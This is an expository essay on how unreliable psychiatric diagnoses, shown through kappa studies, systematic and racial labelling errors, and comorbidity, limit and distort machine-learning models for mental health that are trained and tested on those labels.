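Some of the disagreement in the field trials came from the patients, who may have told the two clinicians different things. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed that source by having doctors diagnose from a shared set of written cases. They randomly assigned two of nine cases to each of 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. The doctors chose one ICD-10 diagnosis per case from a list of 30.

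Agreement was still modest. Boberg and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Alpha has the same scale as kappa but can handle many raters who each see only a few cases. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and would have done so 13% of the time by chance.

The study also compared the doctors' answers with reference diagnoses. The organisers had settled these by consensus, and senior psychiatrists had checked them for the seven cases the organisers wrote themselves. Overall, 66% of answers matched. The doctors usually matched the reference for bipolar disorder (94%), obsessive–compulsive disorder (92%) and depression (88%), but only 37%, 43% and 54% of them chose schizophrenia in the three schizophrenia cases.

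The doctors often made the same mistakes. In the first schizophrenia case, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder, and in the second, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder. A quarter of those who read the third diagnosed bipolar disorder. Boberg and colleagues think that doctors often focused on a conspicuous feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under ICD-10. In the first two cases, the most common answer was not the reference diagnosis, so labelling them by majority vote would have produced the "wrong" label, and asking another thousand doctors would probably not have changed it.

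Experience made no significant difference to how well clinicians agreed. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainees, and doctors with more than 15 years of experience agreed no better than beginners. Developers who pay for senior annotators may therefore not get more consistent labels.

Boberg and colleagues suggest that their figure is close to an upper bound for everyday practice, since the doctors had identical information and only 30 options, and the analysis merged related diagnoses. This is less certain because nobody told the doctors to go through the criteria one by one, which might have helped them agree. Four of the nine cases were also in the schizophrenia spectrum, where agreement was worst, so a different selection would have given a different alpha. The reference diagnoses are open to argument too, and Boberg and colleagues describe them as points of comparison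 rather than a definitive ground truth.

The result for depression is especially odd because doctors in the field trials could barely agree on which patients had it, yet nearly all doctors recognised it in the written case. This is probably because the case was written to meet the criteria for depression, whereas patients like Nadia arrive with diabetes and say they are tired. A developer who tests a model only on written cases like this will see very little of the disagreement that exists in clinics.

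### Why other studies find more agreement

Many studies report much higher figures. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies of adults and found average kappas from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive–compulsive disorder, with anxiety disorders at 0.65 and psychotic disorders at 0.70. It gives no figure for depression. For every disorder, chance accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in kappa between studies, so the average may describe few of them.

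*Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a post on NovoPsych's company blog, summarises a meta-analysis of standardised interviews that trained interviewers gave to the same people days apart. It puts reliability at about 0.63 to 0.64 for both depressive and anxiety disorders.

The highest figures come from fully structured interviews, in which a computer supplies the questions and works out the diagnosis. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, interviewed 60 volunteers this way twice, about nine days apart, with a different interviewer each time. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety, the two disorders with such poor agreement in the field trials. A correction by Hoyer and colleagues (2020) gives 0.85 for having any disorder, 0.29 for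 social anxiety disorder, and 0.90 for PTSD, though only five or six of the volunteers had PTSD.

The kappa for major depression can be 0.28 or 0.77 depending on the study. Three features of the studies probably explain most of the gap.

Measured agreement depends partly on whether the clinicians judge the same interview. Two clinicians who rate the same recording hear identical answers, but if each talks to the patient separately, the patient may mention waking early to one and forget to tell the other. Regier and colleagues note that many reliability figures from the DSM-IV trials came from pairs of clinicians watching the same videotape. In the DSM-III trial, a third of the patients had only one interview, which both clinicians rated.

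Agreement also depends on which patients are studied. The DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients from specialist clinics, and leaving out people with several disorders or confusing symptoms removes the cases on which clinicians are most likely to disagree. Hoyer's volunteers were mostly young, and more than half were university students, so the results are a better guide to agreement in population surveys than in a clinic for veterans in Houston.

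Finally, fixed questions leave less to the interviewer's judgment. In the DIA-X-5, interviewers ask everyone the same questions in the same order, and an algorithm applies the criteria. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from inconsistency in people's answers, and near a diagnostic threshold a small inconsistency can change the diagnosis. Twelve of Hoyer's volunteers met the criteria for social anxiety disorder in one interview but not the other, and for nine of them the two interviews differed on a single criterion.

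Hoyer's and Boberg's results suggest that agreement depends more on the questions asked and the patients assessed than on whether clinicians share the same material. Hoyer's interviewers agreed well even though they met people separately, while Boberg's doctors did not agree well despite reading identical texts. But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and structuring an interview does not guarantee agreement. In *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders*, Kohl, Oswald and colleagues (2026) tested an interview with parents of preschool children who had attention and behaviour problems, and agreement on the children's diagnoses was only 0.44 to 0.52.

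To judge how reliable a set of labels is, a developer therefore needs a kappa from a study that made its diagnoses in a similar way. For diagnoses from hospital records, the field trials are a closer match than the DIA-X-5 study. For DAIC-WOZ, whose labels come from a questionnaire, the relevant figure is how consistently people fill in the form, rather than agreement between clinicians.

### From kappa to a ceiling

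Shani and Stade's remark that reliability limits validity has an exact form, which gives the best score that a perfect model could expect.

Assume that each patient either has depression or does not, and that two clinicians label every patient. They diagnose equally often and are equally accurate. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that once we know a patient's true state, one clinician's mistake tells us nothing about whether the other will make it too. The truth is then the only thing that connects the two sets of labels, and the correlation between them is the product of two others:

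correlation between the two labels = (correlation of truth with label 1) × (correlation of truth with label 2)

The two terms on the right are equal because the clinicians are equally accurate. The term on the left is kappa, because for two clinicians who diagnose at the same rate, kappa and the correlation between their labels are the same number. Therefore:

correlation between the truth and one clinician's label = √kappa

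In the field trials, kappa for major depression was 0.28. Its square root, 0.53, estimates the agreement between one clinician's label and the truth. This is higher than kappa because it reflects the errors of one clinician instead of two.

To turn this into a test score, suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are truly depressed and a clinician labels 300 patients as depressed. Random labelling would get 90 of those labels right, and perfect labelling would get all 300 right. A correlation of 0.53 puts the number of correct labels 53% of the way from 90 to 300, at 201. The clinician therefore misses 99 depressed patients and wrongly labels 99 others as depressed.

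Suppose a developer tests a model against these labels, and the model classifies every patient correctly. It classifies 201 of the 300 patients labelled depressed as depressed, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. It disagrees with the label on 198 patients, so its measured accuracy is 80%, even though the clinician was wrong in all 198 cases. A program that always answered "no" would have a measured accuracy of 70%.

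A second clinician would do worse than the perfect model. With a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would give the diagnosis to only about 149 of the 300 patients labelled with it and have an accuracy of about 70%, no better than the program that always answers "no". A model with an accuracy of 75% would match the labels better than a second clinician, though not as well as the true diagnoses would.

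The next table repeats the calculation for other kappas, again assuming that 30% of patients have the disorder and 30% receive the label. The last row uses the kappa from Hoyer and colleagues.

| Labels | Kappa | Second clinician: accuracy | Perfect model: accuracy | Perfect model: sensitivity | Perfect model: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, field trials | 0.67 | 86% | 92% | 87% | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia, field trials | 0.46 | 77% | 86% | 77% | 0.84 |
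| Major depression, field trials | 0.28 | 70% | 80% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Generalised anxiety, field trials | 0.20 | 66% | 77% | 61% | 0.72 |
| Major depression, DIA-X-5 | 0.77 | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.94 |

Two equally good models for depression could thus have AUCs of 0.76 and 0.94 if the first model's labels came from routine diagnoses and the second's from structured interviews.

For rarer disorders, even the perfect model may be no more accurate than a program that always answers "no". If 10% of patients had generalised anxiety and kappa were 0.20, both would score 90%.

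The calculation changes if clinicians diagnose more or fewer people than are ill. In the example that Aftab discussed, the clinic wrongly diagnoses 135 people for every 85 it diagnoses correctly. Two such assessments, made independently, would have a kappa of 0.26, close to the field-trial figure for depression. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would agree with the clinic on 85% of people, but its measured sensitivity would be only 39%, because the clinic's 135 wrong diagnoses would be counted as cases the model missed.

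This limit comes from the labels in the test set. A model may be more accurate than the labels it learned from if their errors are random and there are enough labels, but noisy test labels will still lower its score.

### How a model can beat the ceiling

The formula depends on clinicians making independent errors. Clinicians in the field trials could not copy each other, but two of them could still make the same mistake because they had learned the same habits. The patterns in Boberg's results suggest that doctors often make the same mistakes for this reason.

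Shared mistakes raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Imagine 1,000 patients at diabetes clinics like Nadia's, 300 of them depressed. The doctors all recognise depression in the 200 who report low mood and miss it in the 100 who, like Nadia, say only that they are tired. Any two doctors would agree about every patient, so kappa would be 1 and the formula would put a perfect model's maximum score at 100%. That model would actually score 90%, because its correct diagnoses of the 100 missed patients would count as errors, while a model that had learned to ignore tiredness would score 100%.

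Clinicians can also inherit errors from one another. *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry* (Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagnoses of 99 patients at a Brazilian outpatient clinic before and after a new clinician took over. Without any structured interview, agreement between the two diagnoses reached a kappa of 0.70 across eight broad groups of disorders. Rocha Neto and colleagues warn that some of this agreement may come from momentum, the tendency of clinicians to keep the last diagnosis they saw. Health records contain many diagnoses that one doctor has carried over from another, so their consistency over the years is weak evidence that they are right.

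A model can also exceed the ceiling if it has information about the labeller as well as the patient. If one doctor in a hospital diagnoses depression freely, another rarely does, and their notes differ in style, a model that uses the notes could learn to recognise the doctor and adjust its answer. Or the model may analyse a recording of the interview on which the label was based, so that it has the same answers the labeller heard, including any the patient would have given differently on another day. A kappa from separate interviews counts such changes as disagreement, so it sets the ceiling too low for that model.

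Suppose a model for depression agrees with 90% of routine diagnoses in a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, 30% are diagnosed with depression, and the kappa between clinicians is 0.28. If clinicians' errors are independent of one another, a model that was always correct would score only about 80%, because the clinician mislabels about 198 of every 1,000 patients. The 90% model disagrees with the clinician on only 100 of those 1,000, so it must give at least 98 patients the same wrong answer as the clinician.

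## What does a model learn from disputed labels?

Van Oosterzee describes supervised models as mimicking experts and argues on that basis that models trained on DSM diagnoses will do patients little good. Much of her argument is convincing, but one step holds only for certain kinds of error.

### The case for inherited faults

One of Van Oosterzee's examples is a program that learned to tell depressed people from healthy ones by their brain scans, with 79–83% accuracy. Psychiatrists had supplied the diagnoses, so the best the program could do was match a psychiatrist's diagnosis. If that diagnosis reveals little about a patient's prognosis or the best treatment, the program's diagnosis reveals no more. She concludes that a supervised model cannot be more valid than its training data.

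She contrasts this with cancer. Programs that sort biopsy slides into cancerous and healthy have reached AUCs above 0.99, and a faster diagnosis helps because it guides treatment. Psychiatric assessments are already fairly cheap, and she doubts that getting the same diagnosis sooner would improve anyone's outcome. Her argument underrates the value of an ordinary diagnosis to someone who would otherwise get none. In the Malawian diabetes clinics, a program that merely imitated a SCID interviewer would have found the 58 people whose depression the clinicians had missed.

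She next argues that high accuracy does not validate the category. Even if a program can find depression in a brain scan, depression may not be a distinct condition of the brain. The accuracy figure only measures agreement with the psychiatrists, and any difference between the depressed and non-depressed groups could produce it, including the drugs that depressed patients take. Similarly, a program might learn to separate people who wear glasses from people who don't, but that would not show that everyone with glasses has the same eye disease.

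A model that discovered a real disease mechanism would look like a failure when scored against disputed labels. Suppose psychiatrists diagnose depression in 300 of 1,000 people. An unknown biological process causes the illness in 180 of those 300 and is also at work in 70 of the 700 people who were not diagnosed. A model that detects this process perfectly will disagree with the psychiatrists about 190 people (120 + 70), so its measured accuracy will be 81% and its sensitivity 60%. The developers would see a mediocre depression detector and probably adjust it to match the diagnoses better, which would make it worse at detecting the process. To recognise that the model had found the process, they would need labels based on the process itself, and nobody can produce those until the process is known.

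Researchers could check whether a model had found such a pattern by following the people about whom the program and the psychiatrists disagreed, so Van Oosterzee goes too far in inferring that we would never know. If many of the 70 later became ill, or if a drug helped the 180 but not the other 120, the program would have found something that the diagnosis misses. Follow-up was already one of Robins and Guze's validators. But researchers are unlikely to run it on a program that has already scored lower on accuracy than its competitors.

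In *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology*, Starke, Elger and De Clercq (2023) interviewed 15 Swiss and German experts on computational psychiatry. Most were similarly sceptical that machine learning could produce better diagnostic categories. One said the process was circular, because researchers feed their assumptions into the program and must then match whatever groups it forms to an outcome they already use. The same expert still expected programs to suggest hypotheses and to make psychiatrists reconsider some labels.

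### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, provided the errors in them are random. Suppose 500 patients have one pattern of symptoms and are all ill, while another 500 have a different pattern and are all well. Clinicians mislabel a random fifth of each group, so 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are labelled "ill". A model that cannot memorise individual patients fits these labels best by predicting "ill" for everyone with the first pattern and "well" for everyone with the second. Its predictions are then correct for all 1,000 patients, although only 800 of the training labels were correct.

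The program may also fit some of the errors if there are few patients or if the symptoms overlap more than these do. But random errors at least become less harmful as the dataset grows.

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose 200 people are all ill with the same symptoms, 100 each in groups A and B. The groups might be men and women, or patients who cry in the consultation and patients who, like Nadia, complain of tiredness. Clinicians label 80 of group A as ill, but only 40 of group B. If a model can distinguish the groups but has no more detailed information about the patients, it will give each person the most common label in their group, so it will label all of A ill and all of B well. The number of errors falls from 20 to 0 in group A but rises from 60 to 100 in group B.

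Testing the model against the clinicians' labels would not expose the problem. The model agrees with them on 80 patients in group A and 60 in group B, for an accuracy of 70%. A model that correctly called all 200 patients ill would agree on 80 and 40, for an accuracy of 60%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that misses half the patients. Even a hundred times as much data would not change that choice, because the proportions would stay the same.

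Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Here the model would put the chance of illness at 80% in group A and 40% in group B, and who gets diagnosed would depend on where someone set the cut-off. At 50%, everyone in group B would go undiagnosed. At 30%, the model would diagnose everyone in both groups, though in a real clinic the lower cut-off would also lead it to diagnose more healthy people.

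Hiding the group from the model works in this example, because a model given 200 similar patients without their groups, 120 of them labelled ill, would classify them all as ill. In practice, a patient's group is hard to hide. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can infer a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Clinical notes, postcodes and recorded speech presumably reveal at least as much.

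Checks for bias can miss the problem as well. If a model reproduced the clinicians' labels exactly, 80 in group A and 40 in group B, its measured sensitivity would be 100% in both groups, and an auditor would find it perfectly fair while it missed 60 people in group B. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* compared groups in four datasets and used a different definition of depression in each:

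- a single question in a survey of 18-year-olds
- a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more
- a four-item screen, followed by a DSM-IV assessment for those who screened positive
- hospital diagnoses or conditions that participants reported themselves

The paper acknowledges that the labels may be noisy but treats the problem as beyond its scope. Its results can therefore show whether a model performs worse for some groups than for others when judged against those labels, but not whether the labels themselves are sound.

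### When nobody made a mistake

In all these examples, the patients really were ill or well, and clinicians misdiagnosed some of them. But a category can also be badly formed, so that its label is of little use even when everyone applies it correctly. Suppose "depression" covers two unrelated illnesses with identical symptoms, and a drug cures one but does nothing for the other. Even if every clinician follows the criteria, kappa is 1, and a model's labels match theirs for every patient, a doctor still can't use those labels to decide who should get the drug. Averaging the answers of ten clinicians wouldn't help, because all ten would give the same label.

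This differs from the shared mistakes that Boberg and colleagues found among doctors reading the schizophrenia cases. Those doctors had departed from the ICD-10 rules, so a panel that applied the rules more carefully could in principle have corrected them. Here, even a careful panel could not separate the two illnesses, because the criteria do not distinguish them. To tell them apart, somebody would have to record something else about the patients, such as whether the drug worked.

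Van Oosterzee gives a real example of a loose category, "eating disorder not otherwise specified", which was the diagnosis for people whose symptoms fell short of the strict criteria for anorexia or bulimia. It accounted for 40–90% of eating disorder diagnoses and was particularly common among men, older people and minorities. People with the diagnosis differed so much that it was of little use in predicting how their illness would develop or what might help. A model that identified them perfectly would have learned to recognise people who had an eating problem and did not fit the other diagnoses.

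Such a model might hold more information than its output shows. To recognise everyone with a mixed label, it may have to learn several signals, perhaps slow speech in some patients and broken sleep in others. But training doesn't reward it for keeping those signals separate, since the same answer counts as correct for both kinds of patient.

### Labels from social media and selected cases

The RSDD dataset relied on Reddit users' statements about their own diagnoses, and some researchers have treated membership of a depression forum as a diagnosis. A 2019 study cited by Shani and Stade found that such signals had poor external validity, so good results on these datasets did not reliably predict how a model would do elsewhere.

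How people were selected explains part of this. To count as depressed in RSDD, Nadia had to see a doctor, receive a diagnosis, believe it and be willing to mention it in public. A model trained to distinguish such people from the controls might do well by learning how people write when they are comfortable discussing their health. Collecting more posts in the same way would not remove this error, because it is systematic.

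In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) studied three text collections that one research community used in its annual contests. They disguised the names because they meant to question common practice, not to single anyone out. The first collection held more than 10,000 essays by schoolchildren, from which teams predicted the writers' current and later psychological health. The second held 1.5 million Reddit posts from 10,000 users, with labels for suicide risk. The third held 3,000 tweets from each of 600 Twitter users, and teams had to identify who had PTSD and who had depression.

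The collections served as benchmarks, the shared tests a field uses to decide which method is best. Mathur and colleagues think the contests' narrow technical aim left out most of what matters about living with a mental illness. That aim also gave the teams no reason to question the labels. Teams were ranked by how well they predicted the labels, so a team that discovered that a tenth of them were wrong would have gained nothing by saying so.

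Developers can also raise a score by choosing which cases to include. *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* used questionnaire answers from 37,959 people in an American health survey and counted a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more as depressive symptoms. The researchers assembled a balanced set of 5,000 clear cases, partly by keeping cases that another model classified confidently and removing unusual ones. Their model was nearly perfect on cases held back from this set, but its accuracy on the full survey population was 67.8%. In that population, it found 66% of the people with symptoms, and only 41% of those it flagged had them. The researchers rightly reported both results, because the first mostly shows how the model performs on patients whose labels no one would dispute.

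Shani and Stade accept that many projects will keep using labels that are easy to collect. They suggest comparing the label with a clinical measure for at least some participants, combining several weak signals, and describing the result accurately, so that readers don't mistake a "Twitter-based depression" variable for a diagnosis.

### The same patients with three different labels

If the label matters this much, a model should learn something different when the label changes but the patients and their data stay the same. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, tested this on the records of 644,387 adults from a network of American community clinics between 2012 and 2019. They trained three decision trees, which are simple models that sort patients by yes-or-no questions. All three could use the same information on demographics, vital signs, chronic illnesses and social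 circumstances.

One tree learned to predict whether a doctor or other provider had entered a depression code. Another predicted whether patients had scored 26 or 27 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, and the last predicted cases in which both were true. These are the results on held-out patients:

| Label | Share labelled depressed | AUC | Sensitivity | Five most influential predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
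| Provider's code | 19% | 0.63 | 0.33 | anxiety diagnosis, white race, being unmarried, smoking, female gender |
| Patient's PHQ-9 score | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.28 | younger age, anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, systolic and diastolic blood pressure |
| Both | about 0.6% | 0.63 | 0.30 | younger age, anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, no hypertension, being heterosexual |

The AUCs are almost identical, and stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 in cross-validation, but the trees relied on partly different predictors. A developer who looked only at the AUCs would think that the choice of label hardly mattered. Tonge and Adams conclude that demographic features weighed heavily in the model trained on providers' labels and less in the others. This holds for race and gender, which were among the top five predictors only in the provider model, but not for demographics in general, because being unmarried mattered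 in all three models and age in two.

Tonge and Adams cite other evidence that fits the result for race. American physicians are less likely to diagnose or address mental health concerns in Black patients than in white ones, and differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gap. In an experiment with simulated patients who probably had depression, physicians were less certain of the diagnosis when the patient was Black, though the cases were otherwise identical. A model trained on such physicians' codes could learn that white patients are more likely to be depressed, just as the model in the two-group example learned that members of group B are well.

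The study can't establish that this happened, because it had no independent measure of who was depressed. Questionnaires also have systematic errors. Shani and Stade mention people who lack insight into their condition and people who tend to agree or disagree regardless of the question. If these errors differ between groups, a model trained on patients' answers will learn them instead.

The extreme cut-off is a bigger problem. To score 26, a patient must report eight of the nine symptoms nearly every day and the ninth on more than half the days, and one of the nine is thinking about death or self-harm. Tonge and Adams chose this level so that physical illness would not account for the scores, a sensible worry in patients with diabetes and similar conditions. But someone who scored 25 counted as not depressed. Only 3% of the people flagged by the questionnaire model had the label, and many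 of the rest may have been seriously depressed. The provider model covered depression of every severity, so the two models differed both in who labelled the patients and in how severe the positive cases were, and either difference could have changed the predictors.

Tonge and Adams therefore repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 20, which 10% of patients reached. Sensitivity rose to 0.49 for the questionnaire label and 0.37 for the combined one, both higher than in the provider model, though the provider model still had higher specificity. However, the predictor rankings come from the models with the higher cut-off, so it is unclear whether race would also have been unimportant at the usual cut-off of 10, which 43% of patients reached.

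The study does establish how often the two sources disagree. Of the patients with a score of 26 or 27, only 44.5% had a depression code. Most developers never see this disagreement, because they use only one source. Tonge and Adams report that, in a review of 19 studies that applied machine learning to depression in health records, only one had used patients' own answers for its labels.

### Race and the diagnosis of schizophrenia

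The best-documented racial difference in psychiatric labels concerns schizophrenia. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) pooled American studies in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*. *The weaponization of medicine* reports their finding that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as white people to receive the diagnosis. Structured interviews did not significantly narrow the gap, although the analysis could have missed a small effect.

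Some of the gap is probably misdiagnosis. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) describes an earlier experiment with 79 patients who had mood disorders according to a consensus of experts. Interviewers who met the patients were more likely to diagnose schizophrenia or a related disorder than experts who read transcripts of the same interviews with all racial cues removed. The interviewers also recorded more classic psychotic symptoms in Black patients than in white ones, but the experts did not. The interviews were structured, so the questions were fixed, but an interviewer still had to decide whether an answer amounted to a delusion. This may help explain why structure alone does not close the gap.

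The study looked for depression that clinicians had missed. A group of clinics in New Jersey had begun giving every new outpatient the PHQ-9. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) scored 15 or more, compared with 2 of 80 white patients (3%). Clinicians are supposed to rule out a mood disorder before they diagnose schizophrenia, so the result suggests they did this less carefully with Black patients. But only ten patients in the two groups scored that high, and only about half to two-thirds of people with such scores turn out to have major depression. Misdiagnosis matters because a patient who really has depression may take antipsychotic drugs for years, and these can cause weight gain, diabetes and movement disorders.

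Other evidence suggests that part of the gap reflects real illness. In Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026), the psychiatrist Mark Olfson describes a survey in which clinicians gave structured interviews to a nationally representative sample of households. The sample did not depend on who had sought treatment, and schizophrenia spectrum disorders were also more common among Black adults in it. When Olfson and his co-authors adjusted for neighbourhood disadvantage, such as poverty and unstable housing, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Disadvantage may therefore raise the risk of psychosis itself, possibly through complications around birth. The interviewers could presumably see whom they were interviewing, so the survey does not rule out bias.

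The labels probably reflect both more illness and more misdiagnosis among Black patients, in unknown proportions. A model trained on them unchanged would reproduce the misdiagnosis. A developer who forced the model to diagnose Black and white patients at the same rate would be assuming there is no real difference in illness, and might deny treatment to Black patients who are ill.

It is also unsafe to assume that adjusting for income accounts for disadvantage. *Fair Machine Learning for Healthcare Requires Recognizing the Intersectionality of Sociodemographic Factors* (Valentine, Charney and Landi, 2024) examined the records of about 2.5 million patients at a New York hospital system. A diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related psychosis appeared in the records of 1.4% of Black men, 0.3% of white men, 0.8% of Black women and 0.2% of white women. Living in a richer area was associated with fewer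 diagnoses among white patients but more among Black patients. The effects were small, and the study had only the median income of each patient's postcode. But a model that treated wealth as protective for everyone would have been wrong about the Black patients in these records.

### How a model could pick up the racial gap

The closest evidence on how this difference might enter a model comes from doctors' notes. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) uses the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients. Of these, 8,114 had a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis, and the rest had anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. A language model classified each sentence from the patient's perspective as negative, neutral or positive. On average, 28% of the sentences about patients with schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses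 were negative, compared with 22% for the other patients.

The researchers then built two statistical models to predict a schizophrenia diagnosis, one with the share of negative sentences and one without. In the model without it, being Black raised the odds of the diagnosis by 10%. When it was included, race on its own no longer had a significant effect, and negative wording was the strongest predictor. A high share of negative sentences also raised the odds more for Black patients than for white patients. If this is right, a model that reads the notes would still find much of the same information in how doctors write, even if a developer deleted race from the dataset.

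Valentine and colleagues interpret negative wording as a sign of the clinician's bias, but people in acute psychosis may be described more negatively because they are more severely ill. The researchers reply that the language model refused to rate the most explicit sentences, such as those about assault or self-harm, so severe symptoms are less likely to explain the result. This only slightly weakens the objection, because a sentence can describe a serious delusion without being explicit. Black patients also had no more negative sentences than others; the negative share of their notes was larger because the notes were shorter. The fuller model also let the effect of wording vary with race, so its figure for race alone may not measure the same gap as the simpler model's.

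The study examined associations in records and did not test a diagnostic product. Language models have been tested more directly. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models changed their diagnosis of an ambiguous case when only the patient's stated race changed in the text. Racial differences can also appear when the label is an outcome instead of a diagnosis. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* tested models that predict how people with psychosis will respond to treatment, and found slightly better performance for white patients in one analysis.

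Developers can sometimes correct a systematic error if they know its size from another source. In the two-group example, if a reliable survey showed that everyone in group B was ill, the developer would know that clinicians had missed 60 people and could treat the "well" labels in that group as doubtful. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* applies this approach to dementia. Its model uses estimates of how common Alzheimer's disease is in each racial group to decide which undiagnosed patients to count as probable cases, rather than assuming they are all healthy. The labels it produced had low error rates in every group.

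Psychiatry would need equally trustworthy estimates. For schizophrenia, they would have to come from surveys like the one Olfson describes, whose interviewers may share some of the clinicians' habits. For depression, a developer would have to choose a questionnaire or interview and a cut-off, and the estimate for each group would depend on those choices.

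## What does comorbidity do to a model that looks for one disorder?

A yes-or-no label for depression puts everyone without depression into one group, whether they are well or have panic attacks, PTSD or a drinking problem. In a clinic, many people in that group are usually ill, which makes it much harder to tell depressed patients apart from them. The depressed patients often have panic attacks and drinking problems too, which makes it harder still.

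### How often disorders occur together

Between 2001 and 2003, interviewers for the US National Comorbidity Survey Replication asked 9,282 adults a fixed set of questions. About 26% had met the DSM-IV criteria for at least one disorder in the previous year. Of those, 55% had one disorder, 22% had two and 23% had three or more. Among 18- to 44-year-olds with a major depressive episode, 76% also met the criteria for another disorder. People with several disorders also tended to be more severely ill. Half of those with three or more disorders counted as serious cases, compared with a tenth of those with one.

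A survey of a single year misses disorders that begin at different times. *Exploring Comorbidity Within Mental Disorders Among a Danish National Population* (Plana-Ripoll, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) used psychiatric hospital records to follow 5.9 million people. The study sorted diagnoses into ten broad groups and checked every pair in both orders. After a diagnosis in any group, people received diagnoses in each of the other groups at at least twice the usual rate.

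Hospital records may exaggerate how often disorders occur together. People with several disorders are more likely to reach specialist care, and a patient who sees several doctors may receive different diagnoses for the same illness. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Mental Health Disorders and Comorbidities Across 4 Decades*, avoided both problems by using a cohort of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had interviewed them up to nine times between the ages of 11 and 45, whether or not they had ever sought treatment. By 45, 86% had met the criteria for some disorder, and 85% of those had met the criteria for more than one. Of the 712 who had ever had depression, an anxiety disorder or a related condition, only 96 (14%) had a single type of disorder, and most of those 96 had it at just one interview.

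Newer comorbidity figures vary with the period covered and the disorders included. Wong, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, persistence, and severity of 12-month and 30-day DSM-5 disorders*, found that 10.6% of 3,053 adults in Hong Kong had had a disorder in the past year, and more than 60% of those had only one. But the survey did not ask about phobias, and its response rate was 26%. *Comorbidity and temporal associations between mental disorders among college students* reports that, on screening questionnaires completed by 72,288 students in 18 countries, 27% screened positive for one disorder in their lifetime and 39% for two or more.

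Diagnoses also often overlap in doctors' records. *Mental and somatic comorbidity of depression* reports that about two-thirds of German outpatients with depression had another mental disorder. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* reports that 48% of American service members with a depressive disorder also had an anxiety diagnosis.

### Why they occur together

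Depression and anxiety may share causes. In the Danish records, a mood disorder raised the rate of later "neurotic" disorders (ICD-10's group for anxiety, obsessions and stress reactions) about as much as a neurotic disorder raised the rate of later mood disorders. The rate was still four times the usual one after 15 years. Plana-Ripoll and colleagues think this supports the idea of shared risks, and genetic studies also support it. If they are right, a model trained on depression labels might detect the shared vulnerability, and its developers would count its prediction as an error whenever that vulnerability led to panic attacks instead of depression.

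One disorder can also lead to another. Someone whose panic attacks keep her at home may lose her job and her friends, and then become depressed. In the student survey, most kinds of earlier disorder predicted the first onset of all the others. That fits this explanation, though a shared vulnerability would produce the same sequence, and the students were recalling their ages at onset. Either way, a patient labeled as not having a disorder may develop it later. Of Danish women who received a mood disorder diagnosis before age 20, 38% received a neurotic disorder diagnosis within five years, so many "no anxiety" labels would soon have been out of date.

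Some of the overlap comes from the wording of the criteria. In *Elemental psychopathology*, Forbes, Neo and colleagues (2023) broke 202 DSM-5 diagnoses and specifiers down into 628 distinct symptoms. Most of these symptoms appear in only one diagnosis, but 231 appear in more than one. Insomnia appears in 22 diagnoses, trouble concentrating in 17 and irritability in 16. Every symptom of major depression also appears in another chapter of the manual.

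Nadia could get a second diagnosis this way. Generalised anxiety disorder requires excessive worry on most days for six months, plus three of six other symptoms. She already has three of those six, which are bad sleep, exhaustion and poor concentration. If she had been ill for six months instead of six weeks, and had worried throughout about her health and her job, she could have met the criteria for both disorders with only one extra symptom.

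Millroth (2026), in *Treating diagnostic frameworks as information systems*, argues that the repetition of symptoms across criteria lists limits how well anyone can tell the diagnoses apart, however skilled they are. This limit would apply to a model that had only a checklist of criteria. A model that also has a patient's history or speech is less limited. Counting how many lists include a symptom can also mislead, since insomnia might be on 22 of them and still be far more common in some of those disorders than in others.

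Shared symptoms can't fully explain comorbidity. Forbes (2023) found in *Implications of the symptom-level overlap among DSM diagnoses for dimensions of psychopathology* that 86% of the possible pairs of diagnoses in her analysis had no symptom in common. Yet in the American survey, 98% of the correlations between pairs of disorders were positive.

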